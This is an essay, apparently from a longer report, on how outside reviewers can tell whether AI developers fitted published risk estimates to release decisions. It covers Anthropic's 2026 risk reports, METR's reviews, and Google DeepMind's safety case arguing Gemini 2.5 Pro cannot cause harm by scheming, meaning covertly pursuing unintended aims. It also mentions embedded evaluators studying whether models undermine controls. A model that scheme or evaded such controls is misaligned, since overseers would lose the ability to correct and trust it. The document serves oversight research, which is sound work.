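*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, found that the company had raised its ratings in two of the four risk categories, neither to above "low". The two categories were misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic corrected its earlier weapons rating after finding that its filters had not covered its contractor platforms for eleven months. The Next Web considered this failure the most serious thing in the report.

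Because of the filter failure, the February rating was too low when Anthropic published it. METR had not reviewed the February sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it might well have missed the problem if it had, because Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, which counts against deliberate concealment, since a company that cared only about looking safe could have fixed the filters and kept quiet. The episode also shows that a favourable outside review is little evidence about facts the developer hasn't discovered.

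Anthropic gave up little by raising the ratings. According to Axios, the company was not slowing its development broadly, and it described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it never intended to release, so keeping that model private did not change its plans. An estimate that rises without affecting any decision is weaker evidence of honesty than one that delays a release. The February report also came out under the new policy but had lower ratings, so the increases do not clearly support Karnofsky's view that lower stakes produce more candid reports.

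The rating for automated research shows how hard it is to follow an undefined label over time. The commentary describes it as staying at "low", though with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. But in February the company had called this risk both "very low" and "low for the time being", so whether the rating seems to have risen or stayed the same depends on which phrase a reader remembers.

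Anthropic also made concessions in August that did not affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz complains that the company several times "essentially concedes" versions of his objections and then carries on as if it had not. If that is fair, it is a warning sign, since a conclusion that stays the same after every concession may not depend on the argument. But a sound objection can also be too small to change the conclusion, especially when the conclusion is a label as broad as "low". To tell the difference, a reviewer would need Anthropic to say how far each concession moved the estimate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked outsiders to look into this, since Anthropic gave it the power in April to request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

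### Other developers

Anthropic's reports have attracted so many specific criticisms partly because the company publishes so much and lets METR see more. A developer that issued a one-line verdict would give reviewers no analysis to criticize. Counting the flaws reviewers find is therefore a bad way to rank companies.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, then its next model, because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is one example of a developer acting on an unwelcome assessment. A single delay is not enough to establish how OpenAI handles such uncertainty in general, but a reviewer would rarely see one from a developer whose estimates always favoured release.

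METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the publication, but METR warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". The report lets outsiders compare the four developers, which is rare, but it does little to rule out that any of them fitted its risk estimates to a deployment decision already made.

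Google DeepMind has also had a single safety case reviewed in detail, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The company had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little contact with the company.

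The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, but found little support for the first part of the argument, the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company had labelled its evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

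The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that its argument concerned deliberate scheming. The reviewers could not tell from the document whether it covered harm from mistakes.

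The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for "severe harm" because Google DeepMind had not defined the term in the safety case. Elsewhere the company had said that society should decide what counts as severe. That view is reasonable, but it leaves whoever writes a safety case free to treat any particular harm as too small to count. The case also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, although the company has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the model was supposed to lack.

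The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or wrote it purely as research. The purpose of the safety case matters more for detecting fitting than any flaw in its argument. If it was a research exercise, its authors had no particular release to justify, and its gaps reflect an early attempt at a new kind of document. If it supported the release, a reviewer would want to know who asked for it and whether the authors finished their tests before the company made its decision.

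## A procedure for reviewers and how much each sign should count

A reviewer needs dated records to learn whether an estimate informed a decision. The reviewer also needs a way to weigh the signs in those records, because honest authors sometimes do most of the things that authors do when fitting an estimate to a decision already made. The seven checks proposed below adapt methods from regulation, banking and accident inquiries, and nobody has validated them on AI safety cases. Researchers could start testing them by having analysts or AI agents write mock safety cases, half of them under instructions to justify a release, and counting how often each sign appears in each half.

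A reviewer should write down what will count as a sign before opening the files. If each of the seven checks independently raised a false alarm for one honest estimate in five, 79% of honest estimates would set off at least one alarm.

### Date the decision, the estimate and the limit

The reviewer starts with a timeline of when the company committed itself to the release, when each version of the estimate was produced, and when the limit changed. The best date for the commitment is usually the day cancelling became expensive because the company had signed customers, booked computing capacity or announced a launch. Formal approval usually comes later. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list deployment decision records and board minutes among the documents that evaluators working inside a company could examine. Contracts, launch calendars and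 version histories would supply the remaining dates.

If analysts began the estimate after that day, it could have informed the decision only if the company was still willing to take the loss. A limit that changed soon after a failing result is also a sign, and public records sometimes show the change. Anthropic's August risk report covers the models it had on 15 July 2026. According to its change log, Anthropic had revised its limit for automated research one week before that date. Under the new wording, steady or slowing AI progress does not cross the limit, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

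These dates give a reviewer reason to ask what Anthropic had measured about its own acceleration when it drafted the new wording. They do not yet justify suspicion. Anthropic published the change and explained that a steady trend might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

A company may also have an innocent reason for starting an estimate late. A release takes months to organise, so companies plan it before the tests finish, and an honest company cancels if the tests go badly. This explanation is more believable if the company has delayed releases before. A company that expects this check could keep the real decision out of the minutes, or file a rough early estimate as cover. In that case, the reviewer can ask the engineers and sales staff when they became sure the launch would happen.

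### Find out what would change the answer

For the second check, the reviewer needs the calculation and a source for each input. In the invented five-factor example, the limit of 1 in 10,000 is 1.6 times the published estimate of 1 in 16,000, so any one factor reaches its switching value when it rises by 60%.

| Factor (all values invented) | First draft | Published | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|
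| Serious attempts a year to misuse the system | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Share of those that yield a working weapon | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of weapons that someone uses | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Share of uses that end in catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The factors can also rise together, in which case an increase of only 10% in each is enough to make the system fail. The first draft's risk estimate was twenty times the limit, so dividing each factor by about 1.82 would have let the system pass.

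Switching values show how fragile a conclusion is, but not whether the author's choices were unusual, so the reviewer also runs a multiverse analysis. If experts think each factor could be anywhere from a third to three times its first-draft value, the reviewer multiplies each factor by 3ᵘ, where u is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1 (a log-uniform distribution). The system passes if the five values of u add up to −2.73 or less, which divides the product of the factors by at least 20. If the factors vary independently, about 1.6% of combinations pass, and the published figure is lower than the estimates from 99.4% of them.

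That result depends heavily on two choices the reviewer makes. If the reviewer centres the same ranges on the published values, 63% of combinations pass and the published figure is exactly in the middle. If the factors always rise and fall together, because one underlying fact drives them all, 23% pass instead of 1.6%. So the ranges should come from people who have not seen the published values, and the reviewer should report the result both with and without the assumption that the factors are independent.

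Anthropic's acceleration is a real case in which the conclusion depends on such choices. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a central estimate of roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's limit is a doubling, so an analyst could defend either conclusion about whether the company had reached it. In its August report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, 1.5% below the limit.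 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An estimate at the low end of a multiverse analysis may still be the best one if good evidence supports each low input or if many of the other combinations make no sense. An author who expects this check can publish narrow ranges or choose a scope that leaves out harms to suit the decision. Scope doesn't appear in the arithmetic, so the reviewer should include it among the choices to vary and recompute the total with each omitted harm put back.

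### Count which way the drafts moved

A reviewer who can get the drafts should list every change to an input, a method, the scope or the wording. Someone who doesn't know which result the company wanted then marks whether each change raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose 14 of 15 changes lower it. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, the chance of 14 or more lowering it would be 16 in 32,768, or about 0.0005.

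If 14 of 15 changes to a risk estimate lower it, that is much weaker evidence of fitting than it would be if honest changes were equally likely to go either way. Careful analysts often start with deliberately pessimistic values and replace them as evidence comes in. If 80% of an honest team's changes lower the estimate, at least 14 out of 15 will do so 17% of the time. If a team is fitting its estimate to a decision and 90% of its changes lower the estimate, the same pattern will appear 55% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.17, or about 3.3. The reviewer should ask the company whether its first draft was meant to be pessimistic, and look for a note written at the time that confirms the answer.

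Where the changes stop can reveal more than their direction. An honest team removing pessimistic assumptions has no reason to stop when the estimate reaches the limit. If a team lowered its estimate in 14 steps, crossed the limit on the last one, and then stopped revising it, the limit probably influenced the work.

If one decision, such as adopting a new model of attackers, changes six numbers, the reviewer should count it once. The size of each change also matters, since an author can hide large cuts among several tiny increases. Fourteen cuts of 20% reduce an estimate 23-fold, and three increases of 1% barely offset that reduction.

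Reviewers should treat differences between a private and a public version the same way. Anthropic's public version gave a firmer verdict than its private August report. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

This check is easy to get around. Authors can settle the numbers in conversation, or in an unsaved session with an AI assistant, and write only one draft. Reviewers could ask developers to save the current draft on fixed dates, whatever state it is in. Outside reviews already provide some of this record. For example, METR (2026) reviewed two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage report.

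### Compare the checking of good and bad news

Next, the reviewer lists every result the analysts had, including those from tests, surveys and attempts to break the safeguards. An outsider labels each result welcome or unwelcome without knowing what happened next. The reviewer then uses run logs, issue trackers and messages to count how often the team reran a test, questioned a participant or brought in another expert.

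Suppose the team rechecked 9 of 12 unwelcome results and 4 of 40 welcome ones. There may be a good reason for this large difference. If the system is safe, alarming results are more likely to be mistakes, and they are also the ones that would lead to expensive action. Anthropic followed up only the five worrying answers in its staff survey, perhaps because it thought those answers were odd.

The reviewer can learn more by rechecking some of the welcome results that nobody rechecked, of which there are 36 in the example. If the reviewer picks 12 at random, applies the team's own procedure and finds mistakes in four, then about 12 of the 36 are probably wrong. Some will become unwelcome once corrected. Even if the motive remains unclear, the check gives the company a list of mistakes to fix.

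A company can even out the counts by rechecking everything lightly. It can also avoid tests that might produce bad news, which leaves few unwelcome results to scrutinise. So the reviewer should also ask for the original test plan and find out who cancelled any of the tests in it.

### Get an estimate from people who have not seen the answer

A second team can estimate the same risk from the same evidence without knowing the developer's figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a version of this, in which reviewers would ideally judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's view. They would also work individually before discussing the case, so that they don't converge on the first opinion they hear.

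To keep the team blind, the developer should withhold the limit and the launch date as well as the estimate, since a team that knows the limit can guess which side of it the company prefers. The developer could also include an older system in the package, so that the team doesn't know which decision is pending.

The second team's estimate will differ from the developer's even if neither was fitted to the decision. Suppose honest teams' estimates typically miss by a factor of three, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of log 3. Two honest teams will then typically differ by a factor of 4.7. A fourfold gap is unremarkable, since the developer's figure will be at least four times lower than the other team's about 19% of the time. It will be at least 32 times lower only about 1.3% of the time.

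Small disagreements about each step can also produce a large disagreement about the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, and they found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each one. If one review team had that much confidence in each component and a second team had 95%, the second team would have only 70% confidence in the conclusion. Both calculations assume that the components are independent and must all hold. The teams should therefore compare their answers component by component, because a large difference between their conclusions may come from seven small ones.

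Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had language models play the experts in a structured forecasting panel, to make the probabilities easier to reproduce. Such panels would make blind estimates easier to get. However, copies of one model will overlook the same things, so a hundred of them may add little to the estimate from one. A developer's own model is also a poor choice for judging that developer's safety.

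When the two estimates differ widely, the developer may know something the second team doesn't, so it should get a chance to explain. The reviewer should note whether the explanation contains facts that someone can check. The developer can game the exercise by choosing a sympathetic team or leaving awkward evidence out of the package. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects its outside reviewers in consultation with the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

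### Look for conduct that contradicts the figure

German banks charged more interest on loans they had reported as safer. A reviewer can look for a similar contradiction at an AI developer by examining its insurance contracts, security budgets, restrictions on its own staff, and internal forecasts.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the company $10 billion. At the published risk of 1 in 16,000 a year, its expected loss is $625,000 a year. If it pays $20 million a year for insurance against that event alone, the premium corresponds to an annual risk of 1 in 500. Insurers charge more than the expected loss, so 1 in 500 overstates the risk the company believes it faces. If they charge five times the expected loss, the implied risk is 1 in 2,500, still more than six times the published figure.

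The company may have bought the insurance because a lender insisted on it, or because the policy also covers smaller accidents. Low spending on prevention is weak evidence for a low estimate. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may spend little even if it thinks the risk is high.

Spending may be more informative about what a model can do. METR advised Anthropic to track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on the inputs to AI research, as early signs of faster progress. A reviewer could use the same figures to test a claim about automation. If a company reports that its models can't do a junior researcher's work, but it has stopped hiring junior researchers and moved their budget to computing, its managers may believe otherwise, or they may just be short of money.

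Staff forecasts are the most direct evidence of what people inside the company believe, provided that staff answer anonymously and before the official figure circulates. The forecasts may still be wrong. METR's trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity made it sceptical that people answer surveys about AI and their work accurately. A reviewer should therefore concentrate on the gap between what staff believe and what the company published. Anthropic already produces one useful record, the internal feedback that its chief executive receives with each risk report. But employees who know that outsiders will read their comments may hold back. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might also move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

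### Record predictions that will come due

Before the release, the developer writes down predictions that will prove right or wrong within months. The reviewer should choose the questions, because the developer will otherwise pick easy ones, and each question should concern a factor in the estimate. For example, the developer could predict whether an outsider will publish a general way around the safeguards by March, or whether the next model will pass a test that this one failed.

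If a developer gives each of 20 unwelcome events a 10% chance, it should expect about two to happen. If six do, that outcome is about 22 times as probable under a true rate of 30% as under 10%. This would show that the forecasts were too optimistic, but not why. A single surprise, such as a new method of attack, could account for several of the six.

To distinguish a preference for release from poor forecasting, the reviewer can ask the same team to forecast 20 events that have no bearing on the release. If the team is as overoptimistic about these events as it was about the release, it is probably bad at forecasting. If only the forecasts that supported the release were too optimistic, a preference is more likely. The German loan study made the same kind of comparison.

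The people who make the decision could also record predictions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that a decision-maker sign a statement saying that they understand the system, the safety argument and the decision well enough. The decision-maker would support this claim by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of the three, and would list what remains unclear. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that companies now work so fast, and use AI to write so many documents, that a coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested it on a real decision-maker.

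A statement written beforehand of which result would stop the release would also help to date the decision, because the executive who wrote it can't easily claim afterwards that no result would have stopped it. The main drawback of scored predictions is that the scores arrive too late for the release in question, so they mostly help a reviewer judge how far to trust the same team's next estimate.

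### Combining the signs

To combine signs, a reviewer multiplies the starting odds that an estimate is fitted by the likelihood ratio of each sign. For example, if the starting probability is 20%, the odds are 0.25. Three independent signs with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2 raise the odds to 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

Signs that share a cause should count once. Suppose new evidence gave a team good reason to lower all five factors. Each revision would lower the estimate, the result would fall at the low end of a multiverse analysis, and a blind team without the new evidence would give a higher figure. Because these three signs have the same innocent cause, the reviewer should count them as one. With a likelihood ratio of 3, they raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

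The starting probability that an estimate was fitted to the decision matters as much as the signs do, and nobody has good data on it. A reader who starts at 5% ends at 39% if the three signs are independent and 14% if they share a cause. For a reader who starts at 50%, the corresponding figures are 92% and 75%. A reviewer should therefore publish the combined likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply it to their own starting probability.

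Checks that find nothing also count as evidence. Suppose the strongest sign appears in 60% of fitted estimates and 20% of others, and each of the two weaker signs appears in 60% of fitted estimates and 30% of others. Failing to find one of the weaker signs multiplies the odds that the estimate was fitted by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. A reviewer who starts at 20% and finds the strong sign but neither weak one ends up back at about 20%. If they reported only the sign they found, the probability would come out at 43%.

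Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI risk estimates. The nearest measurement comes from Bertran and colleagues' experiment with AI analysts, where an auditor's rejection multiplied the odds that the analysis had been deliberately p-hacked by about 2.5. The values below are judgements, and most are close to that figure.

| Sign | Suggested ratio | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to reach a particular figure or verdict | 20 or more | Honest teams rarely receive one |
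| Optimistic forecasts only where the release was at stake | 3–4 | Poor forecasting alone should affect both sets |
| Nearly all draft changes lower the figure | 2–3, or about 5 if they stop at the limit | Cautious first drafts produce the first pattern but not the second |
| Limit loosened soon after a failing result | 2–3 | Some limits do turn out to measure the wrong thing |
| Figure in the lowest few per cent of a multiverse with blind ranges | 2–3 | The author may have better evidence than the people who set the ranges |
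| Estimate begun after cancelling became expensive | About 2 | Busy honest teams also start late |
| Blind estimate at least ten times higher | About 2 | The developer may know its system better |
| Spending or staff forecasts contradict the figure | About 2 | Companies spend for many reasons, and staff may be wrong |
| Only unwelcome results rechecked | 1.5–2 | The habit is common even among people with nothing to gain |

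There are reasonable arguments against using numbers at all. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case considered reporting likelihood ratios for its evidence, but chose verbal grades because the values were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The table has the same problems. Its values are good enough to stop a reviewer from treating three weak signs as proof, but not to distinguish a probability of 60% from one of 70%.

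### Objections

Where an estimate came from doesn't settle whether it is true, as METR's May review of Anthropic's evidence showed, but a reader who can't measure the risk directly still has to decide how much to rely on the published figure. Suppose a reader would guess 1 in 1,000 without any report, and would move to 1 in 4,000 after reading an honest estimate of 1 in 16,000. If the estimate is certainly fitted and contains no information, the reader should stay at 1 in 1,000. If there is a 75% chance that it is fitted, the average of the two guesses, weighted by that chance, is about 1 in 1,200. With a 43% chance, it is about 1 in 1,750. The checks therefore affect how far the reader moves from the first guess, but they can't show that the real risk is high.

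Scrutiny may also discourage candour. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case acknowledged that publishing criticism might deter developers from sharing such documents. If reviewers count draft changes, people may stop writing drafts. Sharing records can also create legal risk. Charnock and colleagues note that once a company has shared board minutes and incident reports, courts may be able to compel their disclosure.

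Reviewers can score in ways that reduce the risk of criticism discouraging publication. They should not count a mistake that the company found and published itself as a sign of fitting. If drafts are missing, the reviewer should record that the check was impossible and leave the odds unchanged, unless the company stopped keeping drafts after learning that somebody would read them. Directing findings at the organisation rather than the person who entered the number also helps. These measures cannot fully remove the risk while publication is voluntary, because a company can always avoid criticism by publishing less.

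Reviewers also have their own stakes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there, but it doesn't bar those who have friends there.

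A reviewer can also be biased toward finding a system unsafe. The people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a technique they took from Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases. This is a good way to find flaws, but anyone who uses it will mostly notice flaws that support that conclusion. The person who searches for signs should therefore not also judge what they show together. Reviewers should also keep their drafts and record the dates. METR's criticisms of Anthropic shrank between versions, which would look bad in a simple count, but readers can check the reasons because METR recorded the changes.

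### What reviewers can see

Most of these checks require records that few outsiders have seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside assessors usually cannot see a company's internal processes, governance or safety culture. A reviewer with only public documents can date changes to a limit, find switching values if the report gives numbers, and score any predictions the company has published.

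METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic gave METR an additional private document on 6 March 2026 and answered questions in a shared messaging channel. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. But even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

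Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report if the report covers a model that has crossed the limit for automated research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusion. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the limit, so a fitted estimate could remove the requirement for an outside review of that estimate.

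The policy also brings reviewers in late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the deployment decision, then send both to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version of the report within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about the company's conduct, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to give them drafts or records of the decision. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound.

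Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still keep evidence from the public. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for research data. METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal that the redactions mattered, but outsiders can't repeat its analysis.

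OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These two projects should reveal a good deal about the evidence behind a risk estimate, but neither is about how executives turn that evidence into a decision.

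OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but also concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and receive any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Continuous presence is especially useful for detecting fitting, because an evaluator who arrives after the release has to reconstruct arguments that people may never have written down. It also prevents companies from inviting reviewers only when they expect good news. However, evaluators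 who share an office with the company for years may come to think like its staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings.

The law requires much less. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. That covers testing a model, but a company can still fit its conclusion after the testing is over. Specialists haven't settled the details either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes both outside information-gathering and deployment decisions among the unresolved problems it surveys.

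California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception probably doesn't cover deliberately shaded estimates, but it might well cover sincere motivated reasoning. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that differs from the statutory definition, and the company handles the legal requirements in separate documents. A reviewer should compare the two sets of documents for the same model.

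Illinois goes further on auditing. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's safety framework requirements. The auditor could establish when a company wrote its risk estimate and whether it followed its own procedure, but would have no duty to ask whether the company fitted the estimate to a deployment decision it had already made.
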